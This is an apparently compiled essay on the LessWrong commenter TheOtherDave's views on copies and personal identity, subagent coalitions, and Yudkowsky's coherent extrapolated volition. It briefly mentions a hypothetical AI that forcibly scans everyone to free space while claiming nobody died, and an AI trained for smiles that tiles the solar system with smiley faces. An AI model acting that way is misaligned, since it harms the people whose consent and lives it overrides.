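# TheOtherDave's LessWrong comments on identity, values and Friendly AI

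## Who was TheOtherDave, and how did they argue?

TheOtherDave was the pseudonym of a commenter on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence that opened in 2009. They were most active from about 2010 to 2013. Their comments deal with, among other things, whether a copy of a person is still that person, what people value, and what goals a very powerful AI ought to have. They almost never set out their views at length. They wrote several thousand replies to other people, many of them a line or two long, so a reader has to piece together TheOtherDave's positions from what they agreed to, objected to and asked.

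Readers of LessWrong vote posts and comments up or down, and a user's total is their karma. Comments are threaded under each post, so conversations branch, and old posts keep getting replies for years. Much of the early discussion grew out of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). When another user assumed that people on the forum must be good at solving their own problems, TheOtherDave replied that they were merely interested in "better ways of doing so."

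TheOtherDave probably had 22,622 karma and 6,916 comments when the profile page was archived. These figures are estimates, because the archived copy runs the counters together as 22622269160, without labels to show where each number ends. The page lists two posts and no wiki edits, which accounts for two of the digits. The rest could also be read as 2,262 karma and 26,916 comments, but that would average less than a tenth of a point per comment. The first reading averages about 3.3 points, which is closer to the 2.9 average of the ten newest comments. The newest comment is on an open thread from May 2017.

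Many archived copies of LessWrong threads have lost the commenters' names, so the attributions here rely on the profile page, copies that keep the names, or exchanges that identify the speaker. The resulting sample is small and uneven, and TheOtherDave may have qualified views they seem to hold in these threads in comments outside the sample.

### What the threads took for granted

Nobody in these conversations stops to explain Friendly AI, uploading or coherent extrapolated volition, so a newcomer needs all three first.

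Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) split the work of building one into three problems: keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a framework for its goals that doesn't wipe out the human species by default. He thought the last was the hard part. In one of his examples, an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. LessWrong commenters liked to argue about the second problem, what the AI should aim at. Yudkowsky had anticipated this and called such arguments "easy, fun, and distracting", because the choice of goal doesn't matter until someone can make an AI keep it.

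Uploading means copying the information in a brain into a computer, which then runs it as a mind. It is called destructive if the scan destroys the brain. LessWrong commenters mostly assumed the engineering would work and argued about whether the result would be the same person.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's answer to what a Friendly AI should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him, because he wanted the box with the diamond and would have asked for box B had he known. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is to get box B. Extrapolation means working out what a person or group would want under improved conditions.

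The AI is to ask what people would want if they not only knew more but also thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The condition about the people they wished they were can rule out something a person has already decided to do. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

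This is a dangerous licence to give anyone, and he hedged it. He named three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred might turn out several different ways. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He thought people helping a friend should stay at short distance, where the friend would readily agree once the matter was explained, and should accept the friend's refusal if the friend has heard the argument and still says no. He did not hold an AI to the same limit.

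"Coherent" refers to combining the wants of individuals into those of humanity. The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wants agree. Agreement is measured by how many people share a want and how strongly and clearly they hold it, rather than by majority vote. Opposition is weighed in the same way, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled preference of 60%. The design also deliberately favours inaction: "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing about something specific, and warnings from our distant future selves count for more than their instructions. In Yudkowsky's example, if those future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, that is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but not much of a reason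 to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. Where the extrapolation gets too chaotic, a young Friendly AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

Yudkowsky expected the essay to go out of date in about a month, then added a note that it had taken two days. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he came to think he had conflated CEV as a starting procedure for an AI with CEV as a description of a nice place to live. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents CEV as something to attempt only with an extremely advanced AI, and only if the builders are extremely confident that they can point the AI at a complicated target. Commenters in the LessWrong threads mostly argued from the 2004 version, including over whether people's wants would agree at all.

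### Two posts

TheOtherDave's first post, *Link: Monetizing anti-akrasia mechanisms*, is a few sentences long and dates from about 2011. ("Akrasia" means acting against one's own better judgement.) It links to an article on Gym-Pact, whose customers agree in advance to pay a penalty if they skip planned workouts. TheOtherDave was amused that the company's service seemed to be charging people money, but admitted this was glib, because the company was spending the penalties on free gym memberships during its trial phase.

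The second post has an argument in it. TheOtherDave (2012), in *[META] 'Rational' vs 'Optimized'*, proposed to stop saying "rational" where they meant "optimal", and invited others to do the same or explain why not. A newcomer had complained that LessWrong applied "rational" to things that don't think at all. TheOtherDave added that the word makes people picture Spock, that it produces silly talk about the "rational" choice of shoe polish, and that it ties people in knots over the local slogan "rationalists should win". The last point is the interesting one. If "rational" names a way of thinking, then saying that rational people generally do better is a real claim and might be false. If "rational" just means whatever wins, the claim is empty, and "optimized" says the same thing with less fuss. They cited a precedent from their own usage, having given up "artificial intelligences" for "superhuman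 optimizing systems" when the second was what they meant. (Yudkowsky had made nearly the same remark about his own terminology in 2004.)

The best-voted reply, from a user called jimrandomh, makes a good objection. An investment can turn out suboptimal because an earthquake hits the factory and still have been rational, since nobody could have known. "Rational" takes account of the chooser's limited information and options, which "optimal" leaves out. TheOtherDave never answered this directly. They came closest in a reply to another user, Manfred, where they distinguished an *optimizing* agent, which picks what best serves its goals, from an *optimized* choice, the available option with the best chance of serving them, and an *optimal* choice, the one that in fact serves them best. That recovers jimrandomh's distinction, but it takes three words where there had been one. They also seem to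 have slipped in saying that a random pick which happens to be optimal "would still be optimized", since a winning lottery ticket is the best choice in hindsight but never had the best chance. Their earlier claim that "optimal" could replace "rational" everywhere without losing information is therefore wrong, but the proposal still works as a personal habit of speech, which is roughly how they presented it.

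### Habits in reply

The same thread shows how TheOtherDave dealt with disagreement, which came up twelve times in 69 comments. Named users' replies there criticize the proposal and don't describe TheOtherDave as a commenter, so the evidence has to come from the exchanges themselves.

Vladimir_Nesov argued that getting better at optimizing isn't obviously the best improvement a human being can make, and that rationality mostly offers a clearer picture of the world and fewer grievous mistakes. TheOtherDave opened with "If I'm understanding you correctly", agreed that rationality in that sense is not a kind of optimization, and added that LessWrong often used the word in another sense. After readers voted this down, TheOtherDave asked the downvoters to explain how "rationality is not that great for most purposes" and "rationalists should win" could be using the word the same way. When a user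 called Zetetic offered a reading of Nesov, TheOtherDave conceded conditionally, replying that if Nesov meant this, they had "completely misunderstood his comment", but that they were "somewhat skeptical" that he did.

TheOtherDave made other concessions unconditionally. In the post, they had blamed the forum's reluctance to change its vocabulary on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. Nesov pointed out that change has real drawbacks, that living with an imperfection is sometimes better than accepting them, and that this might not be relevant here anyway. TheOtherDave's whole answer was "Agreed on all three counts." In their best-received reply in the thread, at nine points, they also conceded a point against their own side, agreeing with someone worried about confusion between "optimal" and "optimist" that it is the same kind of failure as confusing "rational" with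 "rationalize".

*Tapping Out*, by orthonormal, Grognor and Ruby, describes LessWrong's custom for leaving a conversation as a way to signal that further comments would not be worthwhile, without admitting defeat or claiming victory. TheOtherDave's exits in the 2012 thread did this less formally. When thomblake saw a subtle difference between studying rationality and studying optimality, TheOtherDave said they couldn't follow it, told him to use whatever language served his goals, and asked him or anyone else to rephrase. He replied that "rational" describes actions and "optimal" describes outcomes. TheOtherDave thanked him and thought they agreed as far as it went, but said it didn't outweigh their other considerations and kept their usage. The exchange clarified what each meant without changing either's position much.

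The word "endorse" appears at least five times in the post and these replies. TheOtherDave endorses a change of vocabulary, Nesov's use of a word, and other people's choosing words that suit them. To endorse something is to approve of it on consideration, which is different from liking or wanting it, and the difference matters a good deal in discussions of what people value. TheOtherDave also examined their own preferences. Around 2016, beneath Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wrote that a wisher with coherent, stable and self-consistent preferences should be fine. TheOtherDave agreed entirely, and added that their own preferences were not coherent, stable or self-consistent.

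### The subtext question

The most revealing exchange came late, in about 2016, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which advises against using examples from current politics. A newcomer asked why LessWrong discouraged political argument but had no such warning about promoting atheism. They said that religion is about as controversial, and that arguing with a believer feels much like arguing with a political opponent.

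TheOtherDave first said that the forum had a shared position on which religions are correct (none of them) but no shared position on political ideologies. They recognized that this alone wouldn't justify discouraging a topic, since the forum had no shared position on the best brand of car either, and nobody discouraged talk about cars. The difference was that arguments about cars stay fairly civil and productive, while in the forum's experience arguments about ideologies don't. TheOtherDave thought it extremely unlikely that open debate would bring the forum to a "rational" political consensus, and said it hadn't done so so far.

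The newcomer went on to suggest that endorsing an ideology might bias a site's readers towards it, and that this might already have happened with religion. TheOtherDave twice replied "Sure, that's possible", then said they would get to the point and described the subtext they thought they saw. On their reading, the newcomer objected to the forum's endorsement of atheism, was reluctant to say so for fear of downvotes and criticism, and was drawing parallels between religion and politics to imply that the forum was inconsistent. They ended by asking, "Have I correctly understood your subtext?"

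"Perhaps, partially," the newcomer answered, "But I don't think that it is accurate." They were an atheist and liked atheist sites. They enjoyed arguing about both subjects, so politics was not a cover. It bothered them that their philosophical opinions seemed no more rational to them than their political ones. They wanted to know whether LessWrong really was atheist *because of* rationality, which would be welcome support for their own view.

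TheOtherDave was roughly right about the structure of the argument but wrong about the motive. They were at least close about the fear of downvotes, since the newcomer later conceded that the original question had been "perhaps a bit indirect" and was glad not to have been heavily downvoted yet. Telling a nervous stranger what they are secretly up to is risky, and a less patient person might have left. Here the closing question gave the newcomer something definite to correct, and the correction brought out what they had wanted to ask. A different user then gave the fullest answer, explaining that the forum's founding group happened to be mostly atheist but politically mixed, so politics caused quarrels and attacks on religion did not. The same user added that in the early years, people who even mentioned religion without disparaging it could expect heavy downvotes.

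TheOtherDave often states an opponent's case more clearly than the opponent did, so readers of the older threads can easily mistake a sentence taken out of context for TheOtherDave's own opinion. For example, TheOtherDave gave the clearest statement of the charge that LessWrong's attitude to atheism was inconsistent, but was restating someone else's argument.

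## Would an uploaded copy be the same person?

TheOtherDave was willing to call a good enough copy of a person the same person. They also held that there is no fact of the matter about whether the copy is the same person. They argued for these two claims mostly in different threads, and it isn't obvious that the claims are consistent.

### A scan that destroys the original

The longest argument about copies took place in one of LessWrong's welcome threads for newcomers, over whether a duplicate built from a destructive scan would still be the original person. TheOtherDave said that the information was what mattered to them, and that two bodies are the same person if and only if they contain the same information.

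One commenter objected that the original and the copy were two people from the start, however alike. If one killed somebody or fathered a child, the commenter expected the courts to say that the other was not also guilty or also the father. TheOtherDave replied that courts decide a different question from whether two people are the same person. A court might decline to hold someone responsible for what they did ten years ago, but that wouldn't make them a different person.

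The objector then argued that no copy could be perfect, because scanning disturbs the brain's quantum states. A duplicate would match the original only at larger scales, losing detail as a compressed photograph does. TheOtherDave asked whether this fine detail was what the objector valued, then restated the position as a puzzle. On the objector's view, an ordinary person has something, X, that a duplicate lacks. X lasts from year to year, even though the person's information, atoms and energy levels all change, so it can't depend on any of those. TheOtherDave couldn't think of anything else about a person for it to depend on.

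The rule behind this is that if X can stay the same while Y changes, X doesn't depend on Y. The objector believed they were the same person as a year earlier, despite having different quantum states, so by this rule being the same person doesn't depend on quantum states. If it did, TheOtherDave added, people would die constantly. TheOtherDave would have died many times while writing the comment, and would have no particular reason to avoid a machine that made the next replacement appear somewhere else.

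Some people accept that they are constantly replaced. In *What counts as death*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes feeling that, in an important sense, he stops existing each moment and a new person takes his place, while his memories create the illusion of a single thread. He still cares about his successors, who share his personality, relationships and projects. On his view, a copying machine does little that the next second wouldn't do anyway, so his view doesn't help the objector.

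TheOtherDave's rule refutes the idea that a copy must match the original's quantum states exactly, but it is too strong as a general rule. A heap of sand is still a heap after losing a grain, yet whether it is a heap depends on its grains. Identity might likewise survive small or slow changes in something it depends on, but not large or sudden ones. TheOtherDave's own view needs this exception, because they counted themselves the same person as six months before even though their memories had changed. The rule as stated would therefore imply that identity doesn't depend on memory either.

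The objector took roughly this way out. Human beings have physical continuity: some cells last for years, some inert matter stays in the body from birth, and memories overlap. Copying someone and destroying the original breaks that continuity all at once. The objector compared it to a bacterium that buds, where the original cell dies and a near-exact copy lives on. TheOtherDave answered that if the daughter cell were identical, the parent's death at the instant of budding wouldn't matter. Nor did it matter that most of the cells they had consisted of twenty years earlier were dead. (The biology is shaky, since most bacteria divide in two and leave no dead parent behind.)

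If the objector had to become a machine, they wanted to do it slowly. Surgeons would replace one part of the brain at a time with an artificial part that works with the remaining neurons, until after some years nothing biological was left. The objector thought even this would end in death, but they preferred it because the person would go on living and thinking during the change, as part of a hybrid, whereas a destructive scan would kill them instantly. TheOtherDave agreed that slow replacement has a continuity that copying lacks, and inferred that the objector believed in some uniquely important attribute that only the slow process preserves. The objector never said what it was, and had already put the dispute down to different axioms.

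### Killed, and also alive

TheOtherDave agreed that when a perfect duplication destroys the original, it kills the original. Their strangest claim in the thread was that it also kills the person, and that the person survives anyway.

This is not a contradiction if a person can be in more than one place, which TheOtherDave thought was possible. The clearest statement of this view comes from another discussion, about a teleporter that scans a traveller harmlessly and builds a duplicate on Mars. The speaker is almost certainly TheOtherDave, since the other person calls them Dave. Asked whether they would expect to walk out of the machine on Earth or wake up on Mars, they answered "Both," though not simultaneously. They compared it to a Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as facing either of two ways but never both at once.

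Their opponent then supposed that the machine on Mars jams and keeps turning out copies. A user called Dentin would have divided the odds among the copies, so that 99 copies on Mars would leave a 1% chance of waking up on Earth. TheOtherDave instead thought they would stay on Earth with the same probability as before and would also appear on Mars, repeatedly. On this view, killing one copy ends one of the lives that person is living, and the others carry on.

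In the welcome thread, the objector tested the view by asking about damaged and replaced memories. TheOtherDave answered that they would cease to exist if their body lived on without their memories and patterns of interaction, or with another person's in their place. They thought partial loss would also end their existence at some point, but they couldn't say where. If someone restored them from a six-month-old backup, they were content to say that the same person continued, minus some possibly valuable experience. They added that it wouldn't be wrong to say that the restoration destroys a person, because there was no real fact of the matter.

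Finally, the objector asked how many deaths would occur if a scan destroyed the body, a clone was grown later, and the stored mind was copied into the clone. "Several trillion," TheOtherDave replied, one for each cell in the old body. TheOtherDave added that they would continue to exist, but that if the clone had been anybody before the copying, that person would be gone.

Behind these puzzles was the objector's practical fear that people who thought like TheOtherDave might justify scanning others by force to save resources, or that an AI that wanted the space might scan everyone and maintain that nobody had died. TheOtherDave opposed forced scanning and endorsed respecting people's stated wishes and letting them make informed choices about their continued existence. They pointed out that denying people access to destructive scanning also interferes with those choices. They were content with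 anyone considering the procedure being told that one body dies and another is created, with no claim that an existing life continues.

TheOtherDave kept consent separate from survival: whether a scan kills someone doesn't depend on whether they agreed to it. This strengthens the case against forced scanning, because it holds whichever side is right about identity. It may still give less protection than the objector wanted. If a forced scan overrides someone's wishes without killing them, an official or an AI could more easily decide that the savings were worth it. The objector found nothing to disagree with in the reply and apologized for having seemed adversarial.

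### What D could find out in 2034

TheOtherDave defended the "no fact" claim most fully in January 2014, in a thread about continuity in uploading. Another commenter described a procedure that erases someone's memories and puts in new ones, perhaps taken from somebody else, so that only a chain of causes and computations connects the later mind to the earlier one. The commenter asked whether TheOtherDave would expect to experience what this future person experiences.

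TheOtherDave first asked whether the commenter meant something different from whether they would be willing to consider the future person themselves, and the commenter said yes. TheOtherDave then said they didn't know what the question meant, and weren't sure it meant anything, because nobody would ever observe any difference between the two cases. Theories that base identity on memory and theories that base it on continuous experience predict the same observations.

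The commenter took this to be about outside observers and objected that the subject was subjective experience. TheOtherDave hadn't said "external", and made up an example with no outsider in it. Suppose the procedure's result, called D, is alive in 2034. D finds the old discussion in LessWrong's archives and wonders whether he is the same person who posted there as TheOtherDave. He should expect to observe the same thoughts, sensations and memories whether the answer is yes or no. TheOtherDave concluded that D's answer depends only on which model of identity D uses, and that if the two of them disagreed, neither would be wrong, since there is nothing in the world for the models to describe. TheOtherDave accepted that they wouldn't be wrong even if they decided that they and their opponent were the same person, despite sharing no memories or cells.

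The opponent replied that D's opinion was irrelevant. They argued that when TheOtherDave walks into a destructive uploader, TheOtherDave either wakes up in a computer or experiences nothing more, and that one of these happens even if nobody can check afterwards. Someone who experiences nothing more can't report it, and the mind in the computer will remember walking in either way. TheOtherDave asked again what experience would differ. If none would and one party would still be right, TheOtherDave was "profoundly indifferent" to being right in that sense. The opponent said they had rephrased the point as many times as they knew how, and gave up.

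The opponent's logic is stronger. TheOtherDave infers "there is no fact" from "no observation would differ", which requires the further premise that a difference nobody could ever detect is no difference at all. They didn't argue for that premise here. Death is also an awkward case to test it on, because nobody observes their own non-existence, so both sides should expect no telltale experience. The example of D shows that there could be no direct evidence, which is weaker than showing that there is no fact.

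But the same experience of waking up in the computer occurs on both accounts. They can differ only about whose experience it is, so the opponent also has to explain what makes it one person's rather than another's, if D couldn't find that in his memories, his character or anything else. The opponent thought a model of consciousness and a record of events would let someone infer the outcome. That is reasonable in principle, since scientists infer much that they can't observe.

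A theory of consciousness might not be enough to answer the question, though. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin whose brain and body match his own molecule for molecule. He thinks the twin would have the same conscious states, but that if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. By the same reasoning, a theory could establish that an upload is conscious, and even that its experiences match the original's, without settling whether it is the same person.

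In another thread, TheOtherDave nearly conceded the point about logic. Someone worried that a copy might match them in every observable way and yet lack their consciousness. TheOtherDave didn't share the worry, but admitted that nothing they had said "legitimately addresses that concern", and doubted that anything could. Their best argument seems to be that the same doubt applies to ordinary life. Someone's consciousness might expire in the next five minutes, or something might have replaced it five minutes ago without their noticing. A person who refuses to be copied until philosophers settle the question should therefore be just as nervous about living for another five minutes. The argument doesn't rule out an undetectable loss of consciousness, but it implies that uploading is no special reason to fear one, unless physical continuity makes ordinary life safer in some way that the objector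 in the welcome thread didn't manage to explain.

### Storing the same memory once

Around 2013, TheOtherDave discussed how much information has to survive, if information is what matters, in the comments on *Timeless Identity*, a LessWrong post that discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment about a teleporter to Mars. Another commenter had said that an upload would need its general knowledge as well as its memories of particular events. TheOtherDave wasn't sure why they should care if an off-the-shelf encyclopedia replaced their own general knowledge. When the commenter pointed out that general knowledge includes the names and faces of people one loves, TheOtherDave agreed that they wouldn't want to lose those, but still thought uploads could share most general knowledge.

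They explained this with omelettes. Some information, S1, distinguishes what all human ideas of an omelette have in common from all other possible ideas. Further information, S2, distinguishes one person's idea of an omelette from other people's. They expected S2 to be much, much shorter than S1, so storing a separate copy of S1 for each of seven billion uploaded minds would be wasteful when all of them could refer to a single copy. TheOtherDave thought the same might be true of memories of events, because they suspected that people overestimate how unique their life stories are.

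In 2016 they applied the idea to *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, a television series whose viewers all remember much the same episodes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 viewers each have 100 units of memory about the series, 95 shared by everyone and 5 personal. Stored separately, the memories take up 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 units. Stored jointly, they take up 95 + (1,000 × 5) = 5,095 units, about a twentieth of the space, ignoring the pointers that link each mind to the common store. If only 50 units were shared, the total would be 50,050, or about half, so the saving depends almost entirely on how alike people's memories are.

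Nobody in the thread knew how alike different people's memories are. One commenter doubted that anyone could describe an omelette with a few adjustable settings more efficiently than by simulating the neurons involved, and asked for an example of a setting. TheOtherDave couldn't give one, and expected the useful settings to have no English names, much as software can compress a film of a car race by finding repeated patterns in the data without identifying any cars. This is a fair answer about storage, but it doesn't show that a working brain keeps its memories in a form that would let anyone separate the common part from the personal part.

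If the compression loses nothing, it has little bearing on identity, because each mind can recover exactly the memories it had before. Identity becomes a problem when the common version differs from someone's own. One commenter experienced it as a fact that *Buffy* was great, while their boyfriend experienced it as a fact that the series was boring. The commenter objected that they would lose their sense of self if they gained his version. TheOtherDave replied that such opinions would stay private and only the series itself would go into the common store.

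Coming back to the discussion after three years, TheOtherDave wrote that they cared "less and less" about a sense of self that depended on things like their memories and opinion of *Buffy*. They would accept perfect recall of every episode, even though it would overwrite vague memories that nobody else had in quite the same form, and might change their opinion of the series if rewatching it would have done so. They also wouldn't mind learning that they were already an upload and that a glitch had given them a better opinion of the show than the original Dave had held. As a real example, they described finding that peppers, which they used to dislike strongly, tasted pretty good. The change startled them but didn't challenge their sense of self, and they suspected that there were "a million other things like that."

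One change of taste is weak evidence about a million of them, since each might be harmless alone while all of them together produced a different person. TheOtherDave seems to have recognized this. Elsewhere under the same post, the discussion turned to whether someone could rebuild TheOtherDave from their online comments. They thought it might be possible with a standard template for people of their general type, but they weren't comfortable saying that the result would preserve "me", or that the result of living for a thousand years would.

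### Ceasing to exist when there is no fact

TheOtherDave said that they would cease to exist if another person's memories and patterns replaced their own. This seems to conflict with the view that there is no fact about who is the same person as whom.

Their best answer is in the thread where they nearly conceded the point about logic. They imagined sitting down in a copying machine, after which both the original and a copy stand up, and considered whether these people are Dave. TheOtherDave thought that people judge such things by a cluster of features, including memories, personality, location and physical make-up, with no single feature necessary or sufficient. This judgement, which they called F, compares two people on each feature, weights the results by importance, checks them against thresholds, and puts the two in the same bucket or in different ones. If F put the copy in the same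 bucket as the person who sat down, TheOtherDave would expect to get up from the machine twice. They saw no mysterious essence of identity beyond these features.

"I cease to exist" can then mean that F sorts the person before and the person after into different categories. There are facts about which memories and traits survive and about how people judge the result, but no further fact that people might miss. "I expect to wake up on Mars" would similarly mean little more than "I count whoever wakes up on Mars as me". On this reading the two claims are compatible.

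A drawback of this reading is that different people's judgements can conflict. TheOtherDave noted that others still regard Sam as Sam when he loses his memory, and that someone with amnesia may accept other people's word for who they are. So if TheOtherDave lost all their memories and habits, their friends might say that Dave was still there, while TheOtherDave, asked beforehand, would have said that Dave would be gone, and neither would be wrong. The reading also fits badly with TheOtherDave's remark that they could decide to be the same person as their opponent. TheOtherDave thought F was an evolved mechanism that differs between people about as little as digestion does, and nobody can change how they digest food by deciding to.

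The other commenter in this thread complained that all the difficulty was hidden inside F. TheOtherDave agreed that working out F was an interesting problem, but left it to cognitive science. TheOtherDave also asked why it would matter if two people's judgements differed, since they would still agree about who got up from the machine and what each of those people was like.

Chalmers would probably say that whether the copy is the same person matters because survival matters. He distinguishes biological theories, on which a person lasts as long as their brain or body does, from psychological theories, which require continuity of memories and other mental states. On a third kind of theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. TheOtherDave's answers about backups and memory loss mostly fit a psychological theory. Their claim to be on both Earth and Mars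 resembles an idea Chalmers takes from Parfit, that a person can survive as two later people without being identical to either.

Both answers had support among philosophers. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, 38% said the traveller survives and 31% said the traveller dies.

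If shipwrights replace every plank of a ship, Chalmers finds it natural to treat whether it is still the same ship as a partly verbal question, but he thinks the question of personal survival is deeper. TheOtherDave in effect treated both questions the same way. Chalmers also gives the continuity argument more support than the objector in the welcome thread did. He argues that someone could plausibly survive having 1% of their brain replaced each month for 100 months, then asks why it should matter if the replacement took hours or seconds, or happened all at once. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are vital to passing identity along. He leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but would hesitate before trying it himself.

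While writing a reply, the commenter who had complained about F decided that a self extended through time needs only a series of moments, each with memories of the earlier ones, and that this no longer troubled them. They still found consciousness mysterious, but they thanked TheOtherDave and said they would agree to uploading or cloning more readily than they would have that morning.

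## What do people value, and would pleasure be enough?

When discussing what people value, TheOtherDave was inclined to count one body as several people, although in the threads on copying they were happy to count two bodies as one person. They described Dave as a coalition, a changing alliance of subagents (parts of a person with their own wants). At any moment, one group of subagents speaks for the whole.

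### A person as a coalition

The idea came up in a thread about objections to Friendly AI, during an argument over whose wants an AI should extrapolate. The user wedrifid thought that someone whose values clashed irreconcilably with a group's should prefer an AI that extrapolated only that person's wants. TheOtherDave agreed that this holds for a single agent, but doubted that Dave is a single agent.

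wedrifid accepted part of this. Conflicts inside a "messily implemented individual" need sorting out just as much as conflicts between people do. wedrifid's amygdala, a part of the brain that helps to produce fear and other emotions, might even have more in common with another person's amygdala than with wedrifid's ideals. But wedrifid had already decided, at least implicitly, which parts of the lump of matter in the chair to endorse as "me".

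TheOtherDave wasn't sure that Dave had ever done this consistently. Writing as Dave's parts, and calling Dave "it", they said that what Dave endorses, and even how Dave thinks of itself, depends on circumstances, which strengthen some alliances among the parts and weaken others. If so, endorsement can't settle which parts count as Dave, because it comes from whichever coalition is in charge at the time. TheOtherDave thought this was normal for people, who have good social reasons not to admit it, but allowed that wedrifid might be an exception.

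Some of Dave's endorsements are nevertheless fairly stable, which TheOtherDave explained by credibility. Every coalition wants to make commitments that later coalitions will keep, and repudiating an earlier coalition's commitment damages the credibility it needs for its own. So commitments hold for as long as credibility seems worth more than defecting. Suppose a coalition would lose credibility worth 10 units by breaking a promise. It would keep the promise if it stood to gain 3 units by breaking it, but not if it stood to gain 50.

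Coalitions also cheat in smaller ways. Many never repudiate a commitment but don't keep it either, and they offer excuses such as forgetfulness, distraction or akrasia. The arrangement tolerates some of this, and TheOtherDave thought the parts exploit that tolerance.

All this works well enough in everyday life. TheOtherDave expected it to fail if the stakes were high enough, such as when the parts seriously considered that one of them might get to put its values into effect across the world. Even if every part had agreed on what Dave wanted and promised to stick to it, it wouldn't take much to persuade one of them to betray the rest. The betrayal would be even more tempting because the gain might be permanent, and a part that will never need to bargain again has no reason to protect its credibility.

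TheOtherDave's analogy was the United States, which can speak as a single entity through its federal government and president. If the country agreed to join a sovereign world government, the situation that led to the decision might also lead Montana to secede. Or a global market might give parts of New York more in common with parts of Tokyo than with the rest of the country. The federal government could keep making the same statements, but it would no longer be clear that it spoke for Montana or New York. TheOtherDave admitted that the analogy was loose, but said it was the best they could do without getting much more formal.

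The comparison with Montana is loose in ways that affect the argument. Montana has a government and could survive outside the union, but a subagent can't leave Dave's brain. A broken promise also damages Dave's general credibility, so the part that breaks it gets the whole benefit but shares the harm with all the others. The incentive to keep promises is therefore weaker than TheOtherDave suggested, although this fits their observation that people often don't keep them.

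A more basic difficulty is that a single agent with unstable preferences would also keep small promises, make excuses and give in to large temptations. TheOtherDave later admitted to having inconsistent preferences and said this was probably what had been worrying them in the first place, but someone can be inconsistent without being several agents. The coalition is best taken as a model that makes sense of the inconsistency, and TheOtherDave offered little evidence that the brain is built that way.

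### The box, the diamond and what the diamond would buy

The same discussion included a shorter exchange about what it means to value something. One commenter had said that people are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled. A second objected that values depend on knowledge, and gave a half-remembered example from Yudkowsky in which a diamond is in a red box but a person asks for a blue one. The commenter asked which box would make that person happy.

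The second commenter thought that a good AI would let the person take the blue box, persuade them that they really wanted the red one, and only then hand it over. If the blue box contained a horrible death, the AI should withhold it. The first commenter replied that a superhumanly powerful AI would make a third box, put a diamond in it and paint it blue. They also thought the example was faulty, because people value the blue box only as a means to getting the diamond.

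TheOtherDave answered, "Well, they don't value the diamond, either, on this account." Perhaps people value the wealth they expect from the diamond, or what that wealth would buy, or something else. TheOtherDave thought it was hard to tell what people value without assuming that they value the things they trade for. The second commenter added that the person might never have heard of the diamond, and might like blue boxes because their ancestors could exchange one for food at a jeweller's.

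The first commenter then conceded that the second was right, "and so is TheOtherDave". (The copies of this thread omit names, so this concession is also how we know that the remark about the diamond is TheOtherDave's.) The first commenter had dismissed the box because people want it only for what it leads to, and the same is true of the diamond, so they had little choice but to concede. They then restated the problem without any hidden values. Someone who wants the blue box and also wants not to die has two actual wants that conflict, and an AI would have to deal with such conflicts anyway.

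TheOtherDave's point shows that the chain shouldn't stop at the diamond, but it might still end in food, company or pleasure. Trades can't be the whole answer either, because a person who trades for a box with death inside hasn't got what they value. TheOtherDave said only that it gets hard to identify people's values without relying on trades.

An unsigned LessWrong comment, which can't safely be credited to TheOtherDave, suggests that the chain of wants needn't end anywhere. It starts with an example where the chain does end. Someone wants to drive to the shop because they want chocolate, and if the shop stops selling chocolate, they no longer want to go. But someone might want both to marry their partner and to make their partner happy. If the marriage makes the partner less happy, both wants remain. Each want can serve or obstruct the other, and neither is final. The commenter suspected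 that what people call terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, are often just instrumental values that they haven't thought about enough.

A reply to that comment proposed ranking all the possible futures and treating "fulfil my preferences" as a single goal. The author agreed that this could work in principle. It does need a consistent ranking, though, and a coalition may not have one. The same reply mentioned Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining several rankings into one, and wondered what happens to a human being conceived as several agents. A simple case of the problem has three subagents planning an evening:

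| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | exercise | work | television |
| Subagent 2 | work | television | exercise |
| Subagent 3 | television | exercise | work |

If the subagents vote on each pair of options, exercise beats work by two to one, work beats television by two to one, and television beats exercise by two to one. Each subagent is consistent, but the person made up of them has no favourite. What that person does with the evening depends on which two options come up first.

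### Endorsing, desiring and "actually wanting"

*Why are we not starting to map human values?* proposed that people draft a high-level scheme of core values for an AI to follow, and argue about it for years before anyone builds the AI. In the discussion, a supporter of CEV said that a CEV-based AI would give moral answers that people couldn't have thought of but would definitely prefer once they saw them. A sceptic asked why anyone should expect that, since it seemed to require what people endorse, what they desire and what they "actually want", in CEV's sense, to be more consistent with one another than they are.

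The sceptic may well have been TheOtherDave, who also wrote out shrugs and often used the word "endorse". But the exchange doesn't name the sceptic, so the argument has to be judged on its merits.

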